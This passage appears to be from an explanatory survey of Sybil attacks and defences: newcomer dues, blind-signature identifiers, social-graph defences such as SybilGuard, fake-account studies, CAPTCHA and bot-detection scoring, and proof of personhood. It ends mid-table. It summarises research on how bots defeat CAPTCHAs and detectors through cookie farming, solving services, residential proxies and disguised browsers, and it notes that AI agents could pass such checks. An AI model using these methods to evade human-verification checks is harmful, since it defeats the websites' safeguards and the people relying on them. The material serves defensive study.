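The more robust solution is to make newcomers pay dues. Newcomers cooperate with established members, who cheat them in some rounds and cooperate in others. Suppose one member in ten leaves after each round. In a round when dues apply, a cheat who returns as a newcomer has a 90% chance of meeting an established member and getting −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2 points. It has a 10% chance of meeting another newcomer and getting 1 when an established member could have taken 2, a loss of 1 point. The average loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1, or 1.9 points, and the cheat has a 90% chance of still being there to suffer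 it. To cancel the 1-point gain from cheating, dues must apply in a share q of rounds such that q × 0.9 × 1.9 is at least 1, which means established members must cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds.

The dues fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. If the dues are high enough, established members stop deliberately cheating each other, so almost everyone who arrives under a new name is a real newcomer. Newcomers still owe dues because exempting them would also exempt any cheat who came back under a new name. Most members recover part of the loss later by collecting dues from others, but the average payoff in this example still falls from 1 point per round to about 0.95, or to about 0.89 if two members in ten leave each round.

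Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement can do much better in a large group where a few people are malicious or make mistakes. Established members will keep their identities only if they are sufficiently better off than newcomers. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer something from newcomers to established members, since this widens the gap from both sides. Limiting newcomers to small deals until they have proved themselves wastes more, because nobody receives what the newcomers lose.

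Online groups had already arrived at similar customs without the mathematics. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to established buyers immediately. When people traded cards for the game Magic by post, the trader without a reputation had to send first. The harm could also be harder to measure than points in a game. After an impostor deceived an online group of about 400 parents of premature babies, many parents stopped posting, and the group began to check that members really had premature babies. The suspicion put off some newcomers, presumably including parents who needed help.

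### Entry fees and names that nobody can replace

One remedy is to raise C, the identity cost, directly. If every new identity costs enough, members can trust newcomers from the start. The group can avoid wasting the fees by sharing them among its members, though people who stay only briefly won't get all their money back.

Charging a fee is a problem because a dollar matters more to some people than to others. Friedman and Resnick imagine a group in which rich members care about money only a hundredth as much as poor members do. If one member in ten leaves each round, the fee must be at least 111 units to cancel a rich member's 1-point gain from cheating. A poor member would lose 111 points by paying it, but can expect only about 10 points from taking part. A fee high enough to deter rich members from cheating would therefore exclude every poor member. A ticket shop that charged for accounts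 would have a similar problem, since a fee high enough to deter brokers could also keep out fans.

Friedman and Resnick preferred a second remedy, the once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary gives each person at most one such identifier in a particular setting, such as a collection of support groups. People may still use ordinary names there, but others distrust those who do. Someone who chooses the permanent identifier has in effect promised not to come back as somebody else, so the group can trust newcomers who use one. Rich and poor members have the same incentive to behave, because they can no longer pay for a fresh start.

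The intermediary has to know who has already received an identifier, but it doesn't have to know which one. Friedman and Resnick explain the method, called a blind signature, by analogy with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. A woman writes her chosen pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name.
2. The intermediary checks the signature and makes sure that she has not asked before.
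3. It signs the outside of the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet inside.
4. She opens the envelope and shows other members the signed pseudonym.

In the electronic version, she multiplies a new cryptographic key by a random number before sending it to the intermediary, and removes the number afterwards. The intermediary could still guess who she was if a new pseudonym appeared just after her request, so she should wait a random time before using the pseudonym.

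Someone also has to decide how widely each identifier applies. If one identifier covered every online auction, a dishonest seller could not escape a bad reputation by moving to another auction. But a trader who sold both sex toys and children's toys might have good reasons to keep the two businesses separate.

This scheme uses Douceur's central authority but limits what the authority can learn. It has the same main weakness, which is that one person may obtain identifiers through other people. Friedman and Resnick thought most people would be very reluctant to lend their true identities this way. Key Investment Group's alleged purchases of other people's ticket accounts give some reason to doubt this, though a ticket account is worth much less to its owner than a legal identity. Proofs of personhood later tested the idea in practice.

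### Ratings that fake accounts cannot inflate

Friedman and Resnick assumed that a member's public record was accurate. On many websites that record consists of ratings from other members, so someone with free identities can use them to rate themselves favourably. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) asked which methods of turning ratings into scores could withstand this.

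"Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms" (2005) proved that no symmetric method of ranking members by their ratings can prevent someone from gaining rank with fake accounts. A method is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the members are. Suppose a marketplace has 100 sellers who rate one another. An attacker can create 100 fake accounts and have them rate each other in exactly the same pattern. The best-rated seller now has a fake twin in an identical position, and a symmetric method has to give both the same score, even though no real seller rated the fake one favourably.

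A method can avoid this only by treating some members differently from others, usually by calculating scores from one person's point of view. Traupman writes in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* that a system must be fully personalised to be Sybil-proof. Cheng and Friedman analysed scores calculated along paths of trust outwards from a starting point, and gave conditions under which fake accounts cannot increase them.

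For instance, suppose Alice trusts Bob up to $10, Bob trusts Carol up to $4, and nobody else in the marketplace trusts Carol. A score based on the largest amount of trust that can flow along these links gives Carol $4 from Alice's point of view. Carol can create a thousand accounts that trust one another without limit, but any trust that reaches them from Alice must pass through Bob's $4 link, so none of them can score more than $4.

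Carol's thousand accounts can still score $4 each if Alice considers them one at a time. A marketplace that gave each of those accounts $4 of credit could lose $4,000, so it would also need to limit the total credit. A trust score that fake accounts cannot inflate still doesn't show how many accounts belong to one person.

Alice can start with people she knows, but a marketplace that shows everyone the same scores has to choose whom to trust first. The same choice arises when AI agents maintain a shared knowledge base by voting on contributions. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a design for such a system, which can start from accounts that administrators have endorsed and gives every newcomer the minimum voting weight. This combines a small central authority with a form of dues. Johnson tested the design in a simulation with 100 agents and left a full analysis of attacks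 on it to later work.

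## Fake accounts on social networks and the market that sold them, 2006 to 2014

Douceur had shown that when strangers vouch for one another, a few fake identities can admit thousands more. In *SybilGuard*, Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) tried to make vouching safer by relying on friendships that people had formed offline. They assumed that an attacker can create any number of accounts but can persuade only a few real people to trust them, so only a few links would connect the fake accounts to everybody else.

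The defence depends on what counts as a link. In SybilGuard, a link joins two people who know each other well, as colleagues or relatives do, and trust each other not to mount a Sybil attack. They agree on a secret key, for instance over the phone, and use it to authenticate their messages. If Alice is fooled into trusting Mallory, and Mallory then creates a thousand more accounts, Alice still has only one key for Mallory and so only one link to all of them. Yu and colleagues call a link between a real person and an attacker an attack edge, or attack link.

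### How random routes limit fake accounts

SybilGuard has no central authority. Each member decides whether to accept a stranger by checking whether two paths through the network of friends cross. In a small example adapted from one in the paper, each path has two steps. Ann is friends with Ben, Ben with Cara, and Cara with Dev. Everyone has exactly two friends, and a path that arrives from one friend always continues to the other.

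1. Ann's path towards Ben visits Ben and then Cara. Ben's path in the same direction visits Cara and then Dev.
2. Each member keeps a list, for each friendship, of the people whose paths arrive through it. Cara's list for her friendship with Ben has two places, which hold Ben (one step away) and Ann (two steps away).
3. Dev wants to know whether to accept Ann. His own path in the other direction visits Cara and then Ben, so it first crosses Ann's path at Cara.
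4. Dev asks Cara whether Ann is on her list. She is, so Dev accepts her.

Now suppose Ann is an attacker with a thousand fake accounts. Ben's list for his friendship with Ann has two places, so she can enter only two names. When Ben passes the list to Cara, he adds his own name at the top, which pushes one of Ann's off the end. Dev can therefore accept at most two of Ann's thousand fake accounts.

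Each member of the network, however many friends they have, randomly chooses once where to send the paths that arrive from each friend, and never sends paths from two friends to the same place. Paths that enter through the same attack link therefore merge and compete for the same places, so one attack link can admit at most as many fake identities as a path has steps.

The paths must be long enough for two honest members' paths to cross. As in the birthday problem, where two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday, two paths are very likely to cross after visiting only a small part of the network. In a simulated network of a million members, about 1,900 steps were enough for 95% of pairs, so each attack link could admit nearly 2,000 fakes.

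A path can also enter the attacker's part of the network, where the attacker controls what happens next. Members therefore send a path along each of their friendships and take a majority vote. Yu and colleagues simulated about 100 attackers who had 2,500 links to real people between them, and the vote still protected 99.8% of honest members. But this protection only limited the attackers to about 1,900 fakes per link, which would allow nearly five million fake identities in a network of a million real people.

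*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) greatly reduced the number of fakes accepted per attack link. Each member sends out many separate paths, and two members compare only where their paths end. The paper also proves that any method based on the same property of social networks must accept at least some constant number of fakes per attack link, so later designs could improve little on this result.

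| In a simulated network of a million honest members | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Fake identities accepted per attack link | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| Attack links needed for fakes to outnumber real members | 500 | Nearly 100,000 |
| Attack links beyond which the guarantee fails | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |

The difference widens as networks grow. For n honest members, SybilGuard's limit per link grows in proportion to √n log n, and SybilLimit's only in proportion to log n.

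### Real communities that look fake

Both methods also assume that honest members are well connected to one another. Specifically, a random walk from friend to friend should soon be about equally likely to be on any friendship in the network, wherever it began. If honest people form separate groups, a walk that starts in one group may rarely reach another. The SybilLimit paper tested this assumption on data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal and from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. It found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough, and described this as the first evidence that real networks have this property.

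*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard and SybilLimit with two newer methods, SybilInfer and SumUp. It found that all four in effect ranked accounts by how well they were connected to one trusted account. The researchers then built a network of two groups of 256 members each, with few links between the groups. All four methods ranked the trusted account's own group above the other, although every member of both groups was genuine.

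They measured accuracy as the probability that a method ranks a random fake account below a random real one, so guessing scores 50%. In one series of tests, they used 40 links to connect 256 fake accounts to a network of 512 real members. They then gradually divided the real members into two groups without changing the number of members or friendships. As the division grew, the accuracy of every method fell to almost 50%.

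The same pattern appeared in eight real networks, including Facebook friendships among students and joint publications among physicists. The more sharply a network divided into communities, the less accurate the methods were, with a correlation of −0.81. Eight networks are a small sample, and the researchers added the fake accounts themselves. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a newly arrived group of migrants who mostly know each other has few links to the rest of a social network, just as a cluster of fakes does. An attacker could also do better than these tests suggest by choosing links close to the trusted account.

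### How fake accounts made real friends

Neither paper shows how attackers behaved. Renren, then China's largest social network, had 120 million users and a serious spam problem, and it gave researchers access to its records. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied 667,723 accounts that Renren had banned as fake in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*. According to the theory, fake accounts should have many links to each other and few to real people.

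About 80% of the fake accounts had no friendship with any other fake account. The rest formed 7,094 separate clusters, nearly all with fewer than ten members. The largest cluster contained 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 friendships among themselves and 9,848,881 with real users, or 73 outside friendships for every internal one. Its accounts had an average of 155 real friends each. Every cluster had more outside friendships than internal ones, so methods that look for tightly linked groups of fakes would have missed them all.

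Even the links between fakes seem to have been mostly accidental. Yang and colleagues examined the order in which 1,000 accounts from the largest cluster had added their friends. An attacker who wanted the accounts to support each other would probably have linked them first, but the links between fakes appeared at random points in an account's life. The likely cause was the spammers' software, which searched for popular users to befriend. Successful fakes became popular, and fakes accepted nearly every request, so the software sometimes befriended them by mistake.

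These data are somewhat biased because they include only accounts that Renren caught. The researchers' own detector found about 100,000 of them, partly by looking for accounts whose friends did not know each other, so it would tend to miss tight clusters of fakes. But Renren had found the other 560,000 or so by earlier methods, and this bias alone seems unlikely to explain the fakes' nearly ten million friendships with real people.

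Attackers won those friendships by sending requests to a great many people. Real users accepted only 26% of requests from fake accounts, compared with 79% from normal users. The original assumption was partly right, since most people do refuse strangers, but it failed because a refusal does the attacker almost no harm. Attackers also improved their chances by using attractive photographs and approaching users who already had many friends. In a sample of 1,000 fake accounts, 77.3% presented as women, compared with 46.5% of Renren's users.

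Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues tested the assumption on Facebook in *The Socialbot Network* (2011), with approval from their university's ethics board. They created 102 accounts by hand and had software run them for eight weeks. The software posted random quotations to make the accounts look active.

In the first phase, the bots sent requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users, and 976 accepted (19.3%). They then sent requests to 3,517 friends of the users who had accepted, and 1,921 of these accepted (54.6%). The acceptance rate rose with the number of mutual friends, to about 80% among people who shared many with the bot, so each acceptance made requests to that person's friends more likely to succeed. The paper gives a total of 3,055 accepted requests, about 30 per bot, which is somewhat more than the sum of the two phases.

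Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 accounts after users reported them as spam, and all 20 had female profiles. Boshmaf and colleagues saw no sign that Facebook had recognised an organised campaign. In a pilot study, Facebook had blocked 93% of 15 accounts that did not post updates or begin by befriending each other. The 102 accounts did both, and these minor changes seem to have made blocking much less likely, though the pilot was small and the two trials may have differed in other ways. Unlike AI agents, the bots could not hold a conversation, but many people still befriended them.

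Boshmaf and colleagues concluded that it was "not safe" to assume that fake accounts have few real connections, and that using Facebook to detect Sybil attacks would be ineffective. This doesn't refute the mathematics in SybilGuard, because Yu and colleagues had required friendships with strong personal trust, unlike those in online chat rooms. Few Facebook users would have trusted a bot enough to agree on a secret key with it by telephone. Large social networks recorded the weaker kind of friendship, so anyone building a defence on the stronger kind would first have to persuade people to record it.

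### What the companies could see

Fake accounts on Renren had few of their friend requests accepted, which was very useful for finding them even though it had not kept them out of the network. Only Renren could see which requests its users had refused. Yang and colleagues built a detector that combined how often an account sent requests, what share of them people accepted, and how many of its friends knew each other. On 1,000 fake and 1,000 normal accounts, simple thresholds on these measures caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the normal accounts.

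Those rates came from a sample in which half the accounts were fake. If the same false positive rate had applied to all 120 million users, the detector would have flagged about 600,000 real people. Renren used it to ban about 100,000 accounts between August 2010 and February 2011. The deployed version continuously adjusted its thresholds using a method the researchers kept confidential, so its actual error rates are unknown.

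A patient attacker could also avoid some of these signals. In the sample, a limit of 40 requests an hour caught about 70% of the fakes without catching any normal users, but the Facebook bots sent only 25 a day. Renren's rule also looked for accounts with fewer than half of their requests accepted. The bots would have met that condition in their first phase but not their second. As the bots befriended more friends of friends, more of their friends would also have known each other.

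Tuenti, a Spanish social network with about 11 million users, tried a method based on the friendship graph and had much better results than the Renren study would suggest. *Aiding the detection of fake accounts in large scale social online services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) describes the method, SybilRank, which uses random walks to rank every account by how likely it is to be fake. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts ranked most likely to be fake warranted suspension. Tuenti had been inspecting accounts that users reported, and only about 5% of those were fake. *Social networking holds the key to preventing dangerous Sybil attacks* reports that a prototype could process a network of 160 million accounts in 33 hours on 11 rented machines.

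This is consistent with the findings from Renren. The 90% figure describes only the accounts at the suspicious end of the ranking, so it doesn't measure how many fakes ranked higher. A fake account with 155 real friends could easily have looked normal. SybilRank was probably good at finding fakes that had failed to make friends, which helps a company with limited staff but does little against the most successful attackers.

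Boshmaf (2016) describes a later method, Íntegro, that also predicts which real users are likely to fall victim to fakes. In a deployment at Tuenti, its precision (the share of flagged accounts that really are fake) was up to ten times that of SybilRank. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so SybilRank's must have been far below 90% in at least part of that comparison. A plausible reason is that more fakes had befriended real users by then.

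### The price of an account with real friends

Sellers offered both finished accounts and tools to manage them. One program for running fake accounts on Renren cost $37. Boshmaf and colleagues report that socialbots sold on the black market for as much as $29 each. Attackers who made their own accounts needed an email address for each one, which could be free, and a profile, which could use a photograph and some personal details from public web pages. Sometimes they also needed a solved CAPTCHA, which cost a tenth of a cent.

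If each of the 102 Facebook bots had cost $29, they would have cost $2,958 in total, or about 97 cents for each attack link to a real friend. An attacker who reached SybilLimit's limit of ten fake identities per link would then have paid about 10 cents per identity. At SybilGuard's limit of 2,000, the price would have been about a twentieth of a cent.

The cost of an attack depends heavily on the price of the first account. The table below assumes every account makes 30 real friends, as in the Facebook experiment, and a defence treats those friendships as trustworthy. The lowest price, $8 per thousand, is what sellers asked for Gmail accounts. The $1 price for a phone number is invented.

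| Price of one account | Cost of 500 links (defeats SybilGuard) | Cost of 100,000 links (defeats SybilLimit) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.008, a Gmail account around 2010 | $0.14 | $27 |
| $1.008, the same with a $1 phone number | $17 | $3,360 |
| $29, the dearest socialbot | $493 | $97,000 |

These are rough estimates. The last column needs more than 3,300 accounts, and a website would be more likely to notice that many than the 102 in the experiment. A bare account also needs software and a convincing profile before it can make friends. But a better algorithm multiplied the number of links an attacker needed by 200, while an extra dollar per account multiplied the cost of each link by more than 100. A website could therefore get much of the benefit of SybilLimit by making accounts more expensive, without knowing who its users' friends were.

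Phone verification was the obvious way to make fake accounts more expensive, and it had already made Gmail accounts scarce. A spammer who earns a few cents from each account would lose money if each one needed a $1 phone number, but that number adds only about 3% to the price of a $29 socialbot.

The website also doesn't set the price of a phone number. If it accepts numbers from every country, an attacker can buy them wherever they are cheapest, and high prices elsewhere protect only services that need a local number. Refusing numbers from the countries where they are cheapest would raise the attacker's cost, but it would also shut out honest people who live there. A phone number limits accounts only if the website restricts how many can share it. The ticket broker Key Investment Group, for example, allegedly had far more accounts than SIM cards. Either most of those accounts never needed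 a separate number, or the firm could get verification codes another way.

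## Scoring visitors by browser and behaviour, 2014 to 2024

Google had used phone checks only for visitors who looked suspicious. From 2014 it did the same with CAPTCHA puzzles, so many people never saw one. Websites decided whether to treat them as human largely from information their browsers sent in the background.

### From a puzzle to a score

In *Are you a robot?*, Shet (2014) wrote that Google introduced the tickbox because software could now read even the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Google already had a risk analysis that looked at a visitor's behaviour before, during and after the puzzle. Most visitors now only had to tick a box, and Google showed a puzzle when the analysis was unsure. In one week, more than 60% of WordPress's reCAPTCHA traffic and more than 80% of the shop Humble Bundle's got the tickbox without a puzzle.

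By 2017, visitors often no longer had to tick the box, according to The Next Web's *Google's security AI is now so smart it doesn't need to ask* (2017). The third version of reCAPTCHA removed the test. It gives the website a score for how suspicious a visitor seems, and the website decides how to respond (Liu, *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3*, 2018). A site might let most people in and ask the rest for a code sent to their phone. Google recommended installing the program on several pages so that it could compare a visitor's actions across them. This also gives Google a fuller record of what each person does on the site.

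The change to scoring abandoned the original principle that a CAPTCHA should remain effective even if attackers know how it works. Scoring depends partly on secrecy, because an attacker who knew which signals mattered could try to supply them. Google deliberately made its program hard to read.

### What goes into a score

Many companies sell similar judgements to websites. Amin Azad, Starov and colleagues, in *Web Runner 2049*, published in 2020, studied 15 of these bot-management services. The usual arrangement has four steps:

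1. A script on the website collects details of the visitor's browser and sends them to the service.
2. The website reports what the visitor does, such as opening a page or trying a password.
3. The service combines this information into a risk score, often using machine learning.
4. The website compares the score with its thresholds and lets the visitor in, slows them down, shows a CAPTCHA or blocks them.

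A service with many customers can also recognise a bot on one website because it has already seen the bot on another. The signals fall into four broad kinds, and each can make some honest people look suspicious.

| Signal | What might look suspicious | People it may misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | A request from a data centre | Users of privacy networks such as Tor |
| Browser fingerprint | A screen that doesn't match the claimed phone | People whose browsers disguise such details for privacy |
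| Behaviour | No mouse movement | People who use a keyboard, voice control or a screen reader |
| Past visits | No cookies from earlier browsing | People with a new device, or who delete cookies |

A browser fingerprint is a combination of technical details that a browser reports, such as fonts, screen size, processor and graphics hardware. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser and can read on a later visit.

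The services keep their formulas secret, but a simple one might take the odds that a visitor is a bot and multiply them by a factor for each signal. Suppose that data-centre addresses are ten times as common among bots as among people, and that long browsing histories are only a twentieth as common. If the two signals are independent, a visitor with both has 10 × 1/20, or half, the original odds of being a bot, because the long history outweighs the data-centre address.

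Choosing the threshold is harder than calculating the score. One service that Amin Azad and colleagues tested gave common automation tools scores of 70 to 100 out of 100, but gave 17 to a browser that attackers rarely automated. A threshold of 50 would stop the common tools but miss that browser. Lowering the threshold to 15 would also stop that browser, but it would block any person who scored above 15.

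Google's stricter reCAPTCHA setting roughly doubled the share of real users who had to solve a picture puzzle in one study. For their main experiment in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,000 paid participants and gave each of them reCAPTCHA in its "easiest for users" and "most secure" settings. On the easiest setting, 15% had to solve a puzzle, compared with 29% on the most secure setting, and the rest passed with a click.

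### Machines that could pass the picture tests

Visitors rated suspicious by the risk analysis usually had to pick out pictures of a named object. In *I Am Robot* (2016), Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis tested both the risk analysis and the image puzzles. Their software used image-recognition services to label the pictures. It solved 70.78% of reCAPTCHA's image puzzles, taking about 19 seconds each, and 83.5% of the puzzles in a similar test on Facebook.

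The researchers also submitted 700 of the reCAPTCHA puzzles to DeCaptcher, the paid solving service from the 2010 study. It still charged $2 per thousand, but its workers solved fewer than half of the puzzles. Even a version of the software that used no online services solved 41.57%, at practically no cost. In 2010 Motoyama and colleagues had found that software couldn't compete with hired people, and here it could. (The workers may have been new to this kind of puzzle, and 88 of the 700 received no answer in time.)

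A more basic weakness of the risk analysis was that it treated browsing history as evidence of a real person but also trusted Google cookies with no history. Sivakorn and colleagues could create more than 63,000 such cookies a day on one machine, and used them to pass the tickbox at least 52,000 times a day. At DeCaptcher's price, a day's passes would have sold for more than $100. Because anyone could create these cookies in bulk, each new identity cost almost nothing. The researchers suggested requiring an account with a verified phone number, which would have brought back the expense the tickbox was meant to avoid.

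After the researchers reported the problem, Google changed its risk analysis and removed a sample picture that had helped their software. It later altered the pictures to make them harder for machines to recognise. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) found that older attacks had poor success rates against the altered pictures. As with distorted text, the designers could still set attackers back temporarily.

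By 2023 people had no clear advantage over bots at solving CAPTCHAs. Searles and colleagues had 1,400 participants solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their results with those of the best published automated attacks.

| Test | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Software: seconds | Software: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | Under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
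| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |

The software figures come from earlier papers, so people and machines did not face the same puzzles, and some of the attacks may not have worked on the versions in use by 2023. The text figures for people also somewhat understate their accuracy, because they measure how often participants agreed with one another. Ignoring capital letters raises the range to 73–93%. Even so, the picture results mean that a website could no longer treat a correct answer as good evidence of a human.

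*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) reported solving 100% of reCAPTCHA's image tests, meaning that the bot got through in every session, although it usually had to solve more than one puzzle. It needed an average of 2.71 puzzles, while a human subject needed 3.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). The bot's image model was right on its first guess about a picture only 82.4% of the time. The researchers used Google's demonstration page and ran each version of the experiment only 50 to 100 times, so the result doesn't show how long a bot would last on a busy website.

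Their most revealing comparison used the same image recognition throughout. The bot needed an average of 8.38 puzzles per session without any browsing history, and 2.71 with a real user's history and cookies. Passing therefore depended heavily on Google's assessment of the browser, and less on the puzzle than it appeared to.

Plesner and colleagues fine-tuned their model on about 14,000 labelled pictures. *Robot Visions* (2026) claims to break reCAPTCHA at "zero cost and zero shot", where "zero shot" means without training on examples of the task.

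The puzzles still take up people's time. In Searles and colleagues' study, each additional year of age added an average of 0.09 seconds per puzzle, so a 70-year-old would take about 3.6 seconds longer than a 30-year-old. In a separate test of ten CAPTCHAs in a row, 174 of 574 people (30%) gave up before finishing, even though they were being paid. Most websites would show fewer, but customers who give up are a loss to a shop. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 users, concluded that websites should stop using this version of reCAPTCHA.

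Blind people cannot solve picture puzzles, so they are usually offered an audio puzzle, in which they type out spoken words. Software could solve up to 71% of audio CAPTCHAs as early as 2008. Plesner and colleagues write that reCAPTCHA therefore limits how many audio puzzles a user can solve. Blind users may reach this limit, which Google intended for bots.

### How many bots the services caught

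Amin Azad and colleagues tested ten commercial bot-detection services by sending their own bots to the services' customer websites. They chose ten customers of each service where they could, and attacked only accounts they had created. More than 75% of the protected websites stopped the most basic bots. But bots using browsers that are rarely automated, on a Mac or an Android phone, got past up to 82% of the websites.

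Websites that used the same service often got different results. Some may have chosen a lenient threshold to avoid blocking customers, and others may have set up the service badly. A vendor's detection rate is therefore a poor guide to the results a particular shop will get until the shop has chosen its settings.

The researchers in that study had built the bots themselves, which is a weakness. For *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought traffic from 20 sellers who promised visits that looked real. They gave each seller a different secret address on a website that nobody else had reason to visit, so they knew every request came from a bot. Between September and November 2023 they recorded 507,080 requests and checked them with two commercial detectors.

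| Detector | Accuracy its maker advertised | Bots detected | With the researchers' added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataDome | 99% | 55.44% | 76.88% |
| BotD | 99.5% | 47.07% | 70.86% |

The advertised figures may describe ordinary traffic, most of which is less carefully disguised than these bots were. The bots also only had to load a page to earn money from advertisers, so the detectors had very little behaviour to examine. Results varied widely between sellers. DataDome caught 97% of one large seller's requests but only 16% of another's.

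The added rules looked for contradictions within a fingerprint, such as an iPhone without a touchscreen, or between visits, such as a computer whose processor had changed since the day before. A bot's operator can easily alter one detail but may forget others that should change with it. Such rules help much less against an AI agent in an ordinary, unaltered browser, because the browser's details are consistent.

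Venugopalan and colleagues tested the same rules on 2,206 requests from students at their university, and the rules wrongly flagged 3.16% of them. The rules also flagged every request from Tor, which hides a user's location, so the clock and the network address don't match. If the rates for bots and students held for the ticket shop's million visits, adding the rules to DataDome would stop about 10,700 more disguised agents and flag up to 30,000 people. The researchers would show flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them. But Google had introduced hidden scores because CAPTCHAs no longer stopped machines, so disguised agents could pass this check too.

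The researchers argue that bot detection needn't identify anybody, since a website only has to know that a fingerprint is impossible. They point out that a bot can delete its cookies but cannot change the physical quirks of its hardware, so measuring those quirks would catch more bots. It would also be more intrusive, because websites could recognise people who had deleted their cookies to avoid being recognised.

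### Bots behind household addresses

A website can check a visitor's network address before it knows anything else about them. In one test by Amin Azad and colleagues, the simplest bot could read all 1,000 pages from a university address but only four from a rented cloud server. Other services made little or no distinction between the two kinds of address. Where the address mattered, an attacker had good reason to pay for one less likely to be blocked.

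Residential proxy services sell the use of household internet addresses. They pass a customer's requests through an ordinary household's internet connection, so the website receives the household's address instead of the customer's. Some householders agree to share their connection for money. Others have installed a free app without realising that it contains proxy software, or have a device that criminals have infected.

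Blocking one of these addresses may also block the family that lives there, or hundreds of people if their internet provider shares addresses among its customers. The attacker can switch to another household's address. The organisations that hand out addresses, Douceur's implicit authority, still exist, but a proxy company can rent out the addresses they gave to other people.

The bots that Venugopalan and colleagues bought seldom needed residential proxies. Public lists already marked the networks behind 82.54% of their requests as suspicious, yet many of those requests got through. A list of individual bad addresses covered only 15.86% of the traffic. Residential proxies therefore matter most against services that give weight to IP addresses, and a service that relied on addresses alone would be easy to defeat.

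In January 2026 Google took legal action to shut down domains that controlled the devices in IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks, and set Android's built-in protection to remove apps that contained IPIDEA's software. Google estimated that this cut the number of available devices by millions. That probably made household IP addresses scarcer for a time, but customers could turn to other proxy companies, and householders could still sell access to their connections.

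### Letting the device vouch for its user

A website can also ask a trusted company to confirm something about a visitor without revealing who the visitor is. Privacy Pass, which Cloudflare began to support in 2017, was originally meant to spare people, especially Tor users, from solving repeated CAPTCHAs. After a visitor solves one CAPTCHA, their browser creates several random tokens, and an issuer signs them without seeing them, much as in Friedman and Resnick's envelope method. The browser can later redeem one signed token instead of solving another CAPTCHA, and the issuer cannot tell which visitor received that token. This privacy also makes tokens easy to pass on, so someone could pay people to solve CAPTCHAs and collect the tokens for a bot.

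Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, replace the CAPTCHA with device attestation, a check on the visitor's device. When a website asks for a token, an iPhone or Mac sends a disguised request to Apple. Apple uses keys stored in the hardware to confirm that the device is genuine, and checks that its Apple account is in good standing. Apple then forwards the request to an issuer such as Cloudflare or Fastly, which signs it. Apple doesn't learn which website the person is visiting, and the website doesn't learn which device sent the token.

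For a blind visitor with a recent iPhone, this is far better than a picture puzzle. It doesn't help someone who can't afford a supported device, and that person may see more puzzles if websites start treating a missing token as suspicious.

In 2023 engineers at Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites ask for a signed statement about the visitor's device and software. Mozilla and the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers objected that websites could use it to turn away any browser or operating system that the companies signing the statements had not approved. A new browser might never get started, and people who modified their own devices could lose access to much of the web. Critics also feared that websites would use the statements against ad blockers.

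Apple's tokens carried some of the same risk, but Chrome was by far the most popular browser, so websites could more easily have made Google's version compulsory. Google suggested withholding the statement from a small, random share of visits so that no website could insist on it, but that would also have stopped websites from using it to block every bot. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and kept a narrower version for web content inside Android apps.

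Even a perfect attestation shows only that a request came through an approved device. A hired worker, a thief with a stolen phone and an AI agent on its user's own Mac can all supply one. The most successful bots in Amin Azad and colleagues' tests ran on the kinds of hardware that attestation is meant to certify. A token also doesn't show that a customer has only one account, because the website cannot tell whether two tokens came from the same phone.

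Attestation can still raise the cost of an identity, because Apple can limit how many tokens it grants each device. In an invented example, a second-hand phone costs $60, works for 600 days and can get 20 tokens a day. Each token costs half a cent, at least five times as much as a solved CAPTCHA in 2026. A spammer who earns a tenth of a cent per account would have to stop, but the cost would hardly affect a ticket broker.

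## One identity per person: personhood proofs, 2017 to 2026

A ticket broker with fifty phones can get tokens from all fifty, so checking devices won't enforce a limit of four tickets per buyer. The shop needs to count people. It could ask every customer for a passport, but it would then have a record of who went to which concert, which it could match with the records of any other website that checked passports. Since 2017, several projects have tried to give each person one identity without finding out who they are.

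*Proof-of-Personhood* (Borge Chavez, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues, 2017) proposed PoPCoin, a cryptocurrency in which every person would have the same chance of creating coins. Bitcoin, by contrast, rewards whoever contributes computing power, which favours people who can afford many machines. PoPCoin had to make sure that nobody took part twice, but it did not need to know anybody's name.

### Ways to tell that someone is new

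The talk on *Proof-of-Personhood* proposed holding a party where each person gets one token. The organisers announce a time and place, close the doors once everyone is inside, and hand out the tokens as people leave. Parties in different towns have to take place at the same time so that no one can go to two.

A pseudonym party meets Douceur's conditions of nearly equal resources and simultaneous tests, because each person has only one body and everyone attends at the same time. It still relies on the organisers not to keep a few tokens for themselves, so the design has several of them sign jointly. Anyone who is ill, at work or far away has to wait for the next party.

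*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes three methods that don't require people to gather: government documents, biometrics (body measurements such as iris or fingerprint scans) and vouching by existing members.

| Method | How someone might get a second credential | Who might not get a first |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous event | Through a dishonest organiser | People who cannot attend |
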